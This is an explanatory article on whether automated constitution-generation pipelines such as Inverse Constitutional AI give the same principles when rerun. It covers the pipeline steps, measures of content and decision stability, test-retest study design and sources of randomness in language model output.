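# Run-to-run stability of automated constitution generation

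## How a constitution is generated automatically

In AI alignment, a constitution is a list of written principles that people use to judge, explain or train the behaviour of an AI model. Each principle is normally a single sentence that helps to choose between two answers, such as "select the response that is more concise". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can apply the list to particular cases, so its wording has practical effects. People wrote the first constitutions themselves. Since about 2024, researchers have also built pipelines, automated procedures in which a language model turns source material into a constitution. The material may be records of which answers people preferred, public statements about AI, a document or the transcript of a staged debate. A pipeline involves chance at several points and many small design choices, so it may not produce the same principles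 if it is run again. Few researchers have set out to test this.

### Judging and training with a constitution

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. Until then, developers had relied mainly on human feedback. People compared pairs of answers without stating their reasons, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. Constitutional AI instead starts from written principles. *Living constitutions* (2026), a paper on public participation in writing such principles, describes them as something people can now read, cite and dispute.

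To judge answers with a constitution, a language model receives the constitution and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the constitution better. Training takes more steps, and Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give a small example with constitutions of ten principles. They took 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and had a model answer each one. For each answer, they drew one principle at random and had the model use it to criticise and then revise the answer. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and another model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable.

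When principles are drawn at random from a set of ten, each is used in roughly 200 of the revisions and 400 of the comparisons. Replacing one principle therefore changes about a tenth of the training signal.

A constitution's principles can also be chosen without a language model, as in the project that Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes. About 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution by voting on guidelines for AI behaviour. The researchers then used the votes to select guidelines, grouped them by hand and rewrote them as principles. The public constitution in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the project, includes "Choose the response that least invades privacy" and "Choose the response that is most creative".

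Some projects automate only part of the process. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with rules that people had written, such as the items of Anthropic's constitution and statements from psychological theories of value. A language model reworded 185 of them into a standard form, first "The assistant should ..." and then "Choose the response that ...". The researchers checked every result by hand and left 88.5% unchanged. In a fully automated pipeline, the model supplies the ideas as well as the wording, and no person has to approve a principle before it enters the final list.

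### Inverse Constitutional AI

The pipeline with the most detailed public record is Inverse Constitutional AI, or ICAI. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran the logic of constitutional AI backwards: they started from people's choices between answers and looked for a short list of principles that would lead a model to make the same choices. Formally, they wanted the constitution *c* that solves

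$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\operatorname{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c))\ \ \text{s.t.}\ \ |c| \le n\}$$

Here *p_o* stands for the original preferences, and *p_M(c)* for the preferences that a language model *M* produces on the same pairs when it follows the constitution *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The condition on the right limits the constitution to *n* principles, and *n* was five in most of their experiments.

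The formula includes the model *M*, so a constitution is good or bad only relative to the model that applies it. The formula also doesn't guarantee a single best constitution. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. When several tie, chance in the search determines which one is produced.

Nobody can try every possible list of English sentences, so Findeis and colleagues use a shortcut with five steps, illustrated here with one preference pair. A user asks "Can you help me?" The answer labeled as preferred is "Of course! How can I assist you?" The other is a grudging offer that ends "don't expect me to jump through hoops for you". This pair is one of 30 that the researchers generated from three known principles (truthful over false, helpful over useless, polite over impolite), with ten pairs for each. The candidate principles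 and vote counts below are made up for illustration.

In step 1, generation, the pipeline gives a language model, called the generator model, the preferred and rejected answers and asks for the rules that most likely explain the choice. Each rule should have ten words or fewer and begin "Select the response that". By default the pipeline uses two prompts for every pair, because in early trials a single prompt rarely drew out both good and bad traits. One prompt is neutral, and the other tells the model that the selection was meant to find bad samples. For the example pair, the neutral prompt might yield "offers help willingly", "is shorter" and "asks what the user needs", and the other prompt might yield "sounds scripted". All four describe the preferred answer reasonably well, but only one is close to the principle behind the pair, and the generator model can't tell which from the pair alone.

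In Step 2 the pipeline groups similar candidates. An embedding model converts each candidate into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. "Offers help willingly" would probably share a cluster with near-copies from the other politeness pairs, such as "shows eagerness to assist". The experimenter chooses *k* beforehand. In a later study of the same method, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) reduced 400 candidates to 100 clusters.

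Step 3 draws one candidate at random from each cluster and discards the rest. If it draws "shows eagerness to assist", the wording that came from the example pair is lost, but the idea is kept. This is harmless as long as all the candidates in the cluster express the same idea. If k-means had put politeness and brevity into the same cluster, the draw would have picked between two different principles, and the one not drawn would never have been tested. Findeis and colleagues warn that this can happen when *k* is too small, but a larger *k* lets duplicates through.

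Step 4 tests the survivors against the data. A language model reads each pair together with a batch of principles and reports, for every principle, whether it favours answer A, favours answer B or does not apply. The term for a model in this role is the annotator. On the example pair "shows eagerness to assist" favours the preferred answer, which counts as one correct vote. Over all 30 pairs the (invented) totals might look like this:

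| Candidate principle: "Select the response that ..." | Correct | Incorrect | Not relevant | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shows eagerness to assist | 11 | 0 | 19 | +11 |
| asks what the user needs | 9 | 1 | 20 | +8 |
| is shorter | 16 | 12 | 2 | +4 |
| sounds scripted | 1 | 1 | 28 | 0 |

In step 5, the pipeline drops principles that do not help reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. "Sounds scripted" fails both tests. The pipeline then ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top *n*. "Is shorter" has the most correct votes in the table but ranks third because it has nearly as many incorrect votes. It might well make the final five, though nobody had length in mind when constructing the data.

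A judge then receives the whole constitution and a pair of answers, and picks one of the two. Clifford and colleagues use the word executor for anything that turns a list of principles into a decision, whether a language model or a plain rule such as majority vote. If the executor picks "Of course! How can I assist you?", the example pair adds one to the agreement in the formula.

The objective formula scores the list as a whole, but the ranking in Step 5 scores each principle alone, so two principles that are right on the same pairs can both rank high even though the second adds almost nothing. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional last round of clustering to make the selected principles more varied. Clifford and colleagues instead build the list one principle at a time, each time adding the one that most improves majority-vote accuracy on the training data.

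Much of the pipeline's agreement with the data appears to come from the voting. Findeis and colleagues tested this by removing Steps 4 and 5 and picking principles at random from the clusters. On a synthetic dataset of arbitrary tastes (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry), average agreement fell from 86.7% with the full pipeline to 51.7% without the voting, which is close to chance. On a version of AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, with all the labels reversed, agreement fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. The generator model apparently produces many principles that sound plausible but do not fit the data.

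### Other designs

Findeis and colleagues mention two works that rearrange these steps. In a concurrent thesis, Timothy Kostolansky clusters first and then generates principles for each cluster. In a follow-up, Kostolansky and Manyika start from a seed constitution and refine it repeatedly. Other methods differ more because they change the source material.

Grounded Constitutional AI, the method Bell and colleagues propose, uses people's stated reasons as well as their preferences. They argue that preferences alone are not enough, with examples such as a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and gets two polite requests for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one and explained that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. A model that saw only the label might infer that the annotator wanted more detail, since the label supports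 a principle about detail as well as one about tone.

The method produces two kinds of principle through parallel processes. Contextual principles come from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices between answers. General principles come from PRISM, a survey in which respondents described in their own words how AI should behave. Bell and colleagues included general principles because some concerns rarely appear in preference data. For example, if both answers in every pair are safe, annotators' choices won't show whether they care about safety.

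On both routes, a language model first rewrites the human text as one or more principles, which the pipeline then embeds and clusters. For the contextual principles it uses hierarchical clustering, which merges candidates until they are no longer similar enough to meet a set threshold, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be chosen in advance. For the survey it uses a clustering method intended to keep every sizeable group of respondents represented. A language model then summarises the five candidates closest to the centre of each cluster, which avoids ICAI's random draw of one candidate but adds another step of machine writing.

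The two routes also score principles differently. A contextual principle's score is its number of correct votes divided by nine more than the number of relevant cases. The added nine lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies three times and is right every time gets 3/12, or 0.25, while one that applies 300 times and is right on 195 gets about 0.63. Survey principles have no preference pairs to predict, so the pipeline ranks their clusters by how tightly they pack together, as a rough proxy for consensus. The proxy is weak because a tight cluster shows that some people said nearly the same thing, but not how many others would agree. Bell and colleagues caution that the scores do not amount to public support and that the people concerned should discuss and ratify the result. Each route supplies five of the final ten principles.

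In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the grounded constitution to one produced by ICAI. But the ICAI version drew on HelpSteer2 alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference came from the written reasons and how much from the additional survey data. Participants who volunteered safety, ethics or fairness as their reason all chose the grounded version, which suggests that the survey data accounted for much of the preference.

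A model can also supply the reasons in place of people, through simulated debate. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preference pairs but has several personas argue over each one, so that the pipeline gathers competing explanations before it writes any principles. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) uses no preference data. One language model plays a small assembly of characters who propose articles, react to them and argue. The same model then plays a secretary who drafts the constitution, and the debaters vote on it. Most of what the drafter reads in such a pipeline is newly generated in each run, so two runs with identical instructions begin to diverge before the drafting starts.

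In the simpler procedures, a language model writes the constitution in response to a single request. *EigenBench* (2025), which compares how well different models' behaviour fits a given set of values, generated a constitution for conservatism by giving a model a fixed prompt and ten principles from the American philosopher Russell Kirk. It used that single response as the constitution, without clustering or voting.

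The last design replaces the single constitution with rubrics, which are lists of scoring criteria for a particular task. A model can write a new rubric for every prompt it has to judge. Findeis and colleagues tested something close to this as a baseline, adapted from a method named PopAlign. For each pair of answers, the model first wrote down what would make an answer good or bad, then chose between the two. It was given no preference data, so it relied on its default preferences. With GPT-4o, this baseline matched 30% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels, while an ICAI constitution matched 66%. The stability of a rubric generator also has to be checked task by task, because there is no single list to compare.

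### What a test-retest check changes

Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice. If the scores have changed but the people have not, the difference comes from the questionnaire. A test-retest check of a pipeline likewise runs it twice, each time from source material to finished list, and compares the two constitutions by what their principles mean or by the decisions they lead to. The second run can repeat the first exactly or differ in one deliberate way. Four versions of the check are useful, and each acts at a different place in ICAI's five steps.

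| Change | What the experimenter alters | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Wherever chance enters: the text the model generates (Step 1), the starting centres of k-means (Step 2), the random draw (Step 3), the votes (Step 4) |
| Source material | Which pairs the pipeline reads, or their order | Step 1, through the candidates, and Step 4, through the votes |
| Prompt | The wording of the request for principles | Step 1 |
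| Generator model | The language model that proposes principles | Step 1, and often Step 4 and the final judging as well |

The rerun has to come first because it measures the noise floor, which is how much two runs disagree when nothing has changed. If two identical runs share only half of their principles, and a run with a new prompt also shares half of its principles with the original, the new prompt has had no detectable effect.

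Changing the source material affects ICAI in two ways, because the pairs are used both to generate candidate principles and to decide which ones survive. The order of the pairs matters less, since the generator model sees one pair at a time. A pipeline that puts hundreds of public statements into a single prompt is more sensitive to order, because a language model may give more weight to what it reads first or last.

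Swapping the generator model is the hardest change to isolate. Researchers often use one model for every role, as Findeis and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini in a study of biases in preference data. Replacing that model changes which model proposes the principles, which votes on them, and which applies the finished list. If the constitution then differs, the cause might be different principles proposed in Step 1, or different votes on the same principles in Step 4. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to keep the annotator and executor fixed while replacing the generator.

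## Measuring whether two runs agree

Each of these checks produces two lists of English sentences to compare. Two principles can count as the same if they have the same wording, have the same meaning or lead to the same decisions, and a pair can match by one of these criteria but not another.

Clifford and colleagues print two lists of principles, selected from ICAI candidates using different rules. One includes "Select the response that uses bullet points for clarity" and the other "Select the response that uses a list format for clarity". Most readers would say these mean the same thing. They will usually lead to the same decisions too, except when an answer has numbered steps, which are a list format but not bullet points.

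Principles with different meanings can also lead to the same decisions. "Is shorter" and "leaves out the disclaimer" pick the same answer in every pair if the longer answers in the data are longer only because of their disclaimers. And the same wording can lead to different decisions when two annotators interpret it differently.

Content stability is the degree to which constitutions from different runs contain principles with the same meaning. Decision stability is the degree to which those constitutions lead to the same decisions on the same cases. Many formulas for content stability come from feature selection in statistics, where an algorithm picks a few useful variables out of many, such as the genes that best predict a disease. Researchers there want to know whether the algorithm would pick the same variables from a new sample.

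Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, argue that a swap between two nearly identical variables should count as stable, because the information stays the same. They also describe a harder case, in which two whole sets carry the same information although their members differ, and write that all existing measures rate this as unstable. Comparing constitutions by their sentences misses the same kind of equivalence, which is a good reason to compare the decisions they lead to as well.

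### Matching the principles

Counting shared words takes little compute but works badly here because every ICAI principle begins "Select the response that", which gives even unrelated principles four words in common. It makes sense to remove that opening before using any of the methods below.

An embedding model, the same tool that ICAI uses for clustering, gives each principle a vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

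$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\mathbf v_a\cdot\mathbf v_b}{\lVert\mathbf v_a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v_b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embedding vectors point the same way. Two principles match if their similarity exceeds a cut-off that the experimenter chooses. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (Jain, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used a cut-off of 0.70 to compare the themes that language models found in an interview. Embeddings are fast, but they tend to capture topic better than direction, so "gives more detail" and "gives less detail" may score as similar even though they favour opposite answers.

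A language model acting as a judge can catch such reversals. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Dhole and Agichtein compared machine-written rubrics with human-written ones by having a model rate the similarity of each pair of criteria from 0 to 9. For each criterion, they kept the highest rating it received against the other list. The average of these ratings over the machine-written criteria is precision, and the average over the human-written criteria is recall. When the lists come from two runs of a pipeline, neither is the standard, so the two averages show how well each run's criteria are matched in the other.

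Best ratings can overstate agreement because several principles can share the same partner. Suppose one run produces five principles about politeness, while the other produces one about politeness and four about other things. All five of the first run's principles match the other run's single politeness principle well, so the lists look almost identical when rated from the first run's side. Bommert and Rahnenführer avoid this by allowing each item at most one partner. Their method links every cross-list pair that is similar enough, then keeps as many links as possible without using any item twice (a maximum bipartite matching), which leaves one match in this example.

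They also give a faster greedy version, which takes the most similar pair, removes both items and repeats. This can miss a match. If A1 resembles both B1 and B2 while A2 resembles only B1, pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 and B2 unmatched, whereas pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 would match all four. The shortcut is unnecessary for lists of five or even thirty principles.

### Turning matches into a score

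Here are two invented constitutions of five principles, lined up after one-to-one matching:

| Run 1: "Select the response that ..." | Run 2: "Select the response that ..." | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| is more concise | avoids unnecessary words | Yes |
| is polite | is courteous to the user | Yes |
| gives concrete examples | includes specific examples | Yes |
| admits uncertainty | explains its reasoning | No |
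| follows the requested format | avoids stereotypes | No |

The Jaccard overlap divides the number of matches, *m*, by the number of distinct principles in the two lists together:

$$J=\frac{m}{n_1+n_2-m}=\frac{3}{5+5-3}=\frac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

Each list also shares 60% of its items with the other, so "60% overlap" in one paper and "0.43 overlap" in another may be the same result.

How impressive three matches are depends on how many different principles the pipeline could have produced. Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists with Jaccard as the most widely accepted measures of this type, corrects for that. With *t* possible items, lists of length *k* and *o* items in common, it is

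$$KI=\frac{ot-k^2}{k(t-k)}$$

Two lists of five principles drawn at random from 100 would share 0.25 principles on average, so three matches are far above chance and the index is 0.58. If the lists were drawn from only ten principles, they would share 2.5 on average, and the same three matches would give an index of 0.20.

No one can count the possible principles in English, but chance overlap can be estimated by simulation. Bommert and Rahnenführer draw random lists of the right lengths, match them by the usual rule and average the results. An experimenter could draw the lists from all the candidates that the pipeline has proposed. Another possible baseline is the similarity between lists that ought to differ. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated five rubrics for each of a set of image-generation instructions. Rubrics for the same instruction had an average similarity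 of 0.763, while rubrics for different types of instruction scored 0.563. On a scale where 0.563 counts as zero and identical rubrics count as one, the reruns score about 0.46.

Pairwise matching gets awkward with more than two runs, because "is brief" may match "is concise" and "is concise" may match "is clear" while "is brief" does not match "is clear". Coding the principles into themes avoids this problem. The researcher pools the principles from all runs, shuffles them, hides which run each came from and has people or a model sort them into themes. This produces a table with a row for each run and a column for each theme. A theme's recurrence rate is the share of runs in which it appears. If the theme is one principle in several wordings, this is also the recurrence rate of that principle.

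Recurrence and overlap are closely related. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, prove that over *M* runs

$$\text{average number shared by two runs}=\bar k-\sum_f s_f^2,\qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

where $\bar k$ is the average list length and $\hat p_f$ is the recurrence rate of item *f*. Say that six runs return five principles each. Three principles appear every time and four others appear in three runs each. The constant ones have no variance, the other four have 0.3 apiece, and two runs share 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 principles on average. All the instability comes from principles that sometimes appear and sometimes don't, and those at 50% contribute most.

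Results from Jain and colleagues show why it helps to report recurrence rates beside the summary score. They ran each of three models six times on one transcript of an interview about art therapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best on which themes were present, with a kappa of 0.907 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). Yet its two most frequent themes each appeared in only five of the six runs, and four others appeared in three or four. Six runs make 15 pairs, and if a theme is missing from even one run, at most 10 of those pairs can agree about it. The published themes could not produce a kappa of 0.907, so that figure must come from a more lenient way of counting.

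Order can matter too. ICAI ranks its candidates and keeps the top few, and some executors let the highest-ranked applicable principle decide. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by looking at every pair of shared principles. A pair is concordant (*C*) if both runs put the two in the same order and discordant (*D*) if they don't. The version that Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, include in their survey of rubric metrics also allows for ties, *T*, in either ranking:

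$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

On short constitutions it is nearly useless. Three shared principles make only three pairs, and two random orderings agree perfectly one time in six.

### Comparing decisions

Decision stability needs no matching. The experimenter applies both constitutions to the same held-out cases, with the same executor, and counts how often the decisions coincide:

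$$p_o=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\!\left[\hat y_i^{(1)}=\hat y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

When there are two answers to choose from, coin flips would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, and rescales what is left. For agreement of 73%, the rate that Clifford and colleagues found between two executors using the same principles, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.73-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.46$$

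Chance agreement is 50% only if the choices are balanced. If the answer shown first is chosen in 80% of cases under both constitutions, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 73% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.16. Swapping the order of the answers in half the cases makes the correction for chance easier to trust.

This problem is more serious for single principles, because an annotator may also say that a principle does not apply. In Clifford and colleagues' main experiments, the ICAI principles were relevant to about 14% of cases on average. Two annotators who marked cases as relevant at random, at that rate, would agree on 76% of them. Clifford and colleagues therefore report how often annotators agree that a principle applies separately from how often they favour the same answer when both think it does.

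Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among more than two runs, treating each run as a rater. The formula is $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$. It divides the disagreement found among the runs, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1. *iRULER* (2026) uses it to measure agreement among five repeated scorings of the same essays.

The choice of cases affects all of these numbers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a scoring model named Jev that outputs a probability with each verdict. Over five passes, its verdict changed only on items whose average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A test set full of easy cases would make almost any two constitutions look alike, so the cases should resemble those the constitution is meant for.

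### How the choice of measure moves the score

The definition of a match may affect measured agreement more than anything the pipeline does. Skalnes and colleagues compared rubrics from three models with expert rubrics for 105 health questions, scoring the overlap by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the same rubrics, F1 was around 0.5 when they told the judge to call two criteria similar if they measured the same thing, but as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically entail the other.

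The choice of cut-off has a similar effect. Of the criteria written by Anthropic's Opus 5 that the original answer already met, 69% had an expert counterpart rated 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 9. The share fell to 41% at a cut-off of 5, 22% at 7, and 3% at 9. These figures compare a model's criteria with experts' criteria rather than two runs, but anyone who uses a judge to match reruns has to choose a cut-off on the same kind of scale.

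Vague principles can make runs seem to agree more than they do, because each one matches many others. "Provides the most helpful information" could plausibly match a principle about detail, accuracy or relevance, so a pipeline that produces general principles will appear more stable than one that produces specific ones like "gives the dose in milligrams". One-to-one matching reduces this effect, since each vague principle can be used only once, but two lists of vague principles will still match almost completely.

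Skalnes and colleagues tested how broad criteria are by having a model edit an answer just enough to meet, or fail, one criterion, then counting how many verdicts changed in the other rubric. They called the criterion irrelevant if no verdicts changed, matched if one did, and general if several did. Of the generated criteria that the original answer failed, 82–87% were irrelevant to the expert rubric. The same method could test principles from two runs. For example, a model could make an answer more concise to suit a principle from run 1, and the edited answer could then be checked against the supposed counterpart from run 2 to see whether it does better there too. This takes more work than computing a similarity score, but it measures how the principle affects verdicts.

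Longer constitutions also share more principles by chance. Two random lists of five principles from 100 possibilities share 0.25 on average, while two random lists of 30 share nine. Unequal lengths lower the measured agreement. If a constitution of five principles is wholly contained in one of ten, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.5.

The way a result is reported can overstate agreement. Kan and colleagues had three families of models write rubrics for the same 400 image comparisons. Rubrics from two different families shared at least one dimension in 91.5% of cases and at least half of the smaller rubric's dimensions in 62.0%. The average overlap was 0.534. A typical rubric has only three or four dimensions, so the 91.5% figure is weak evidence of agreement.

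Nogueira and colleagues counted at least 15 stability measures in feature selection alone, and they repeat a warning that having so many options can lead researchers to pick whichever makes their method look most stable. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the measure and cut-off before looking at the results, reporting results for a few other cut-offs, and having people check a sample of the matches and non-matches by hand.

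### Designing a test-retest study

Repeating runs with every setting unchanged gives the noise floor. Clifford and colleagues report an example for annotation. When different models applied the same ICAI principles to the same pairs, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time. When one model repeated its own annotations, agreement was only 80.5%. About 20 of the 28 points of disagreement between models therefore occur even without changing the model.

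The annotator's share of the noise varies widely between set-ups. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge model Luna assessed 82 pairs twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 (86.6%). In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five repeats on 99.2% of 510 items. The SWE Atlas criteria were each meant to test one thing and make sense on their own, unlike ICAI principles such as "is more descriptive and elaborate".

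The noise floor can also depend on what is being tested. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 scored 100 rubric items from each of two generator models five times. Its scores were inconsistent on 2% of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured with one generator holds for another, and they need repeat runs in every condition, not just the baseline.

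Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, offer a template for testing prompts. They had GPT-3.5 classify texts such as tweets and party manifestos, up to 500 at a time. For the intra-prompt score, they ran the same prompt 30 times and computed Krippendorff's alpha. For the inter-prompt score, they used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the prompt ten times at each of 25 settings, from nearly faithful to garbled, and ran every version three times. They suggest investigating whenever alpha drops below 0.8. A drop is more worrying among faithful paraphrases, because garbled ones may lower alpha only by no longer making sense.

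Two of their precautions carry over directly. They kept the instruction about output format fixed while they varied the rest, and they filtered out replies in the wrong format. Without the filter, one task looked much less stable than it was, because the model sometimes answered with a sentence instead of a code number. The formula does not carry over, because alpha needs fixed categories, and a constitution has none until someone has coded its principles into themes or applied them to cases.

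Suppose the experimenter wants to test three prompts, three generator models and three samples of the source material. Changing one factor at a time requires a baseline and six alternatives, which makes 42 runs at six repeats each. Crossing all the factors gives 27 combinations, which makes 54 runs at two repeats each. The crossed design takes 12 more runs, but every prompt appears in 18 of them, whereas each alternative prompt appears in only six runs of the one-at-a-time design. The crossed design also reveals interactions that the one-at-a-time design can't detect, such as a rewording that disrupts one generator's output but not the others'.

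The results can then be split into sources of variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\sigma^2_{\text{source}}+\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}+\text{interactions}$$

The quantity on the left can be any number that each run yields, such as its reconstruction accuracy (the share of held-out human preferences that its constitution reproduces) or a 1 or 0 for whether a given principle appeared. In an example with three prompts and four runs each, again with invented figures, accuracy varies between runs of the same prompt with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two points). The averages for the three prompts have a variance of 1.5. Noise alone would give averages of four runs a variance of 4/4 = 1, so differences between the prompts contribute about 0.5. Someone who ran each prompt only once would see differences of several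 points and attribute them all to the wording.

Re-annotating a saved set of principles is enough to separate the annotator's variation from the rest. Annotation accounts for most of the cost. Clifford and colleagues estimate that one ICAI run took about 100 model calls to generate candidates and 10,000 to annotate them. Repeating the generation step thirty times would take fewer calls than a single full run, so there is little reason not to check how much the raw candidates vary.

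### What a few runs can show

Jain and colleagues argue that six runs are enough partly because they allow 15 pairwise comparisons. But the comparisons are not independent, since a single unusual run distorts five of them. Using six runs instead of three reduces the standard error by about 29%. (They report 41%, which is how much larger the error is with three runs than with six.) Even with six runs, the recurrence rate of any one principle remains very uncertain.

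The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution on the assumption that runs are independent.

| Principle appears in | Observed recurrence rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 runs | 0% | 0% to 46% |
| 3 of 6 runs | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| 5 of 6 runs | 83% | 36% to almost 100% |
| 6 of 6 runs | 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 0 of 30 runs | 0% | 0% to 12% |
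| 15 of 30 runs | 50% | 31% to 69% |

A principle that appears in three of six runs could be rare or almost always present across future runs. If a principle's true rate is *p*, the chance of missing it in all six runs is $(1-p)^6$, which falls to 2.5% only when *p* reaches 0.46. So a principle that never appeared in six runs might still appear in almost half of future ones.

Comparing conditions takes even more runs. It takes about 39 runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that a new prompt lowers a principle's recurrence rate from 80% to 50%. Estimating average overlap across the whole list takes fewer runs because it pools many principles, so a small study can provide a useful estimate of overall stability but almost no evidence about which principles are stable.

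Adding test cases doesn't make up for having too few runs. With 128 cases, the size of Clifford and colleagues' AlpacaEval test set, 73% agreement has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. With 400 cases, the margin is about four. These margins apply only to the two constitutions being compared. If the pipeline has produced no others, nobody knows whether a third would agree with them equally well.

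### Reliability is not validity

A reliable procedure gives the same result each time, but it is valid only if that result is right. Barrie and colleagues note that a highly stable classifier may be consistently wrong, whereas low stability is a good indicator that accuracy will suffer when someone repeats the analysis. A pipeline that ignored its source material and always returned "is helpful, honest and harmless" would have perfect content stability but reveal nothing about the people whose preferences it was supposed to summarise. A stability study should therefore report reconstruction accuracy alongside agreement.

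Repeated runs can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of language models that check whether other models followed instructions, measures verdict stability and reasoning stability separately. Verdict stability is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. To measure reasoning stability, the study groups the explanations by meaning and takes the largest group's share of all runs. Similarly, an executor may choose the shorter of two answers under both constitutions, once because of a principle about brevity and once because of a principle about clarity. The decision is stable on that pair, but the constitutions would lead to different choices if the shorter answer were less clear.

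Many programs let the user fix a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. A pipeline with a fixed seed may return exactly the same text every time. This repeatability is useful for checking someone's calculations, but it is very weak evidence of stability, because the same pipeline might return a different constitution under another seed or after someone adds a comma to the prompt.

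A cached reply has the same effect as a fixed seed, and the researchers who tested Luna bypassed the cache in the second round for that reason or a similar one. The opposite mistake is to let something change unnoticed. Jain and colleagues correctly used six different seeds, but their prompt template included the seed number as a run label, so the six prompts differed slightly. A model name that ends in "latest" can also point to a new version from one run to the next. For a true rerun, the experimenter should use fresh seeds, turn off the cache, log the exact model version and keep every character of the prompt the same.

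## Rerunning with nothing changed

Most of the evidence on plain reruns, where only chance varies, comes from replicate runs that Findeis and colleagues made to put error bars on their accuracy scores, not to test stability. They printed some of the resulting constitutions in an appendix, so readers can check whether the principles recurred.

### Where chance enters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how the scores become probabilities:

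$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the model is choosing between only two tokens and their scores are one unit apart, it picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at 0.5. In Step 1 of ICAI, an early difference like this changes the rest of the sentence. After "Select the response that", one run may continue with "is" and another with "avoids", and the two runs will probably produce different principles.

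Even at a temperature of zero, where a model always takes the top-scoring token, its output often varies between identical runs. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three leading models of the time which party should win in 500 US appeal cases that had split the judges. They sent each question 20 times, with identical text and a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. GPT-4o's answers varied even with a fixed seed.

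This is a strict test, since one deviant answer in 20 makes a question count as unstable. A model that deviates on 5% of calls would fail it 64% of the time. The cases were also chosen to be hard, but generating principles is hard in a similar way, because several answers are defensible. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found neither analysis unsound, and the model had weighed the arguments differently.

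Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect that rounding causes the differences, but they can't confirm it because the models are proprietary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A cloud service may split the same calculation differently from one call to the next, or send it to different hardware. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

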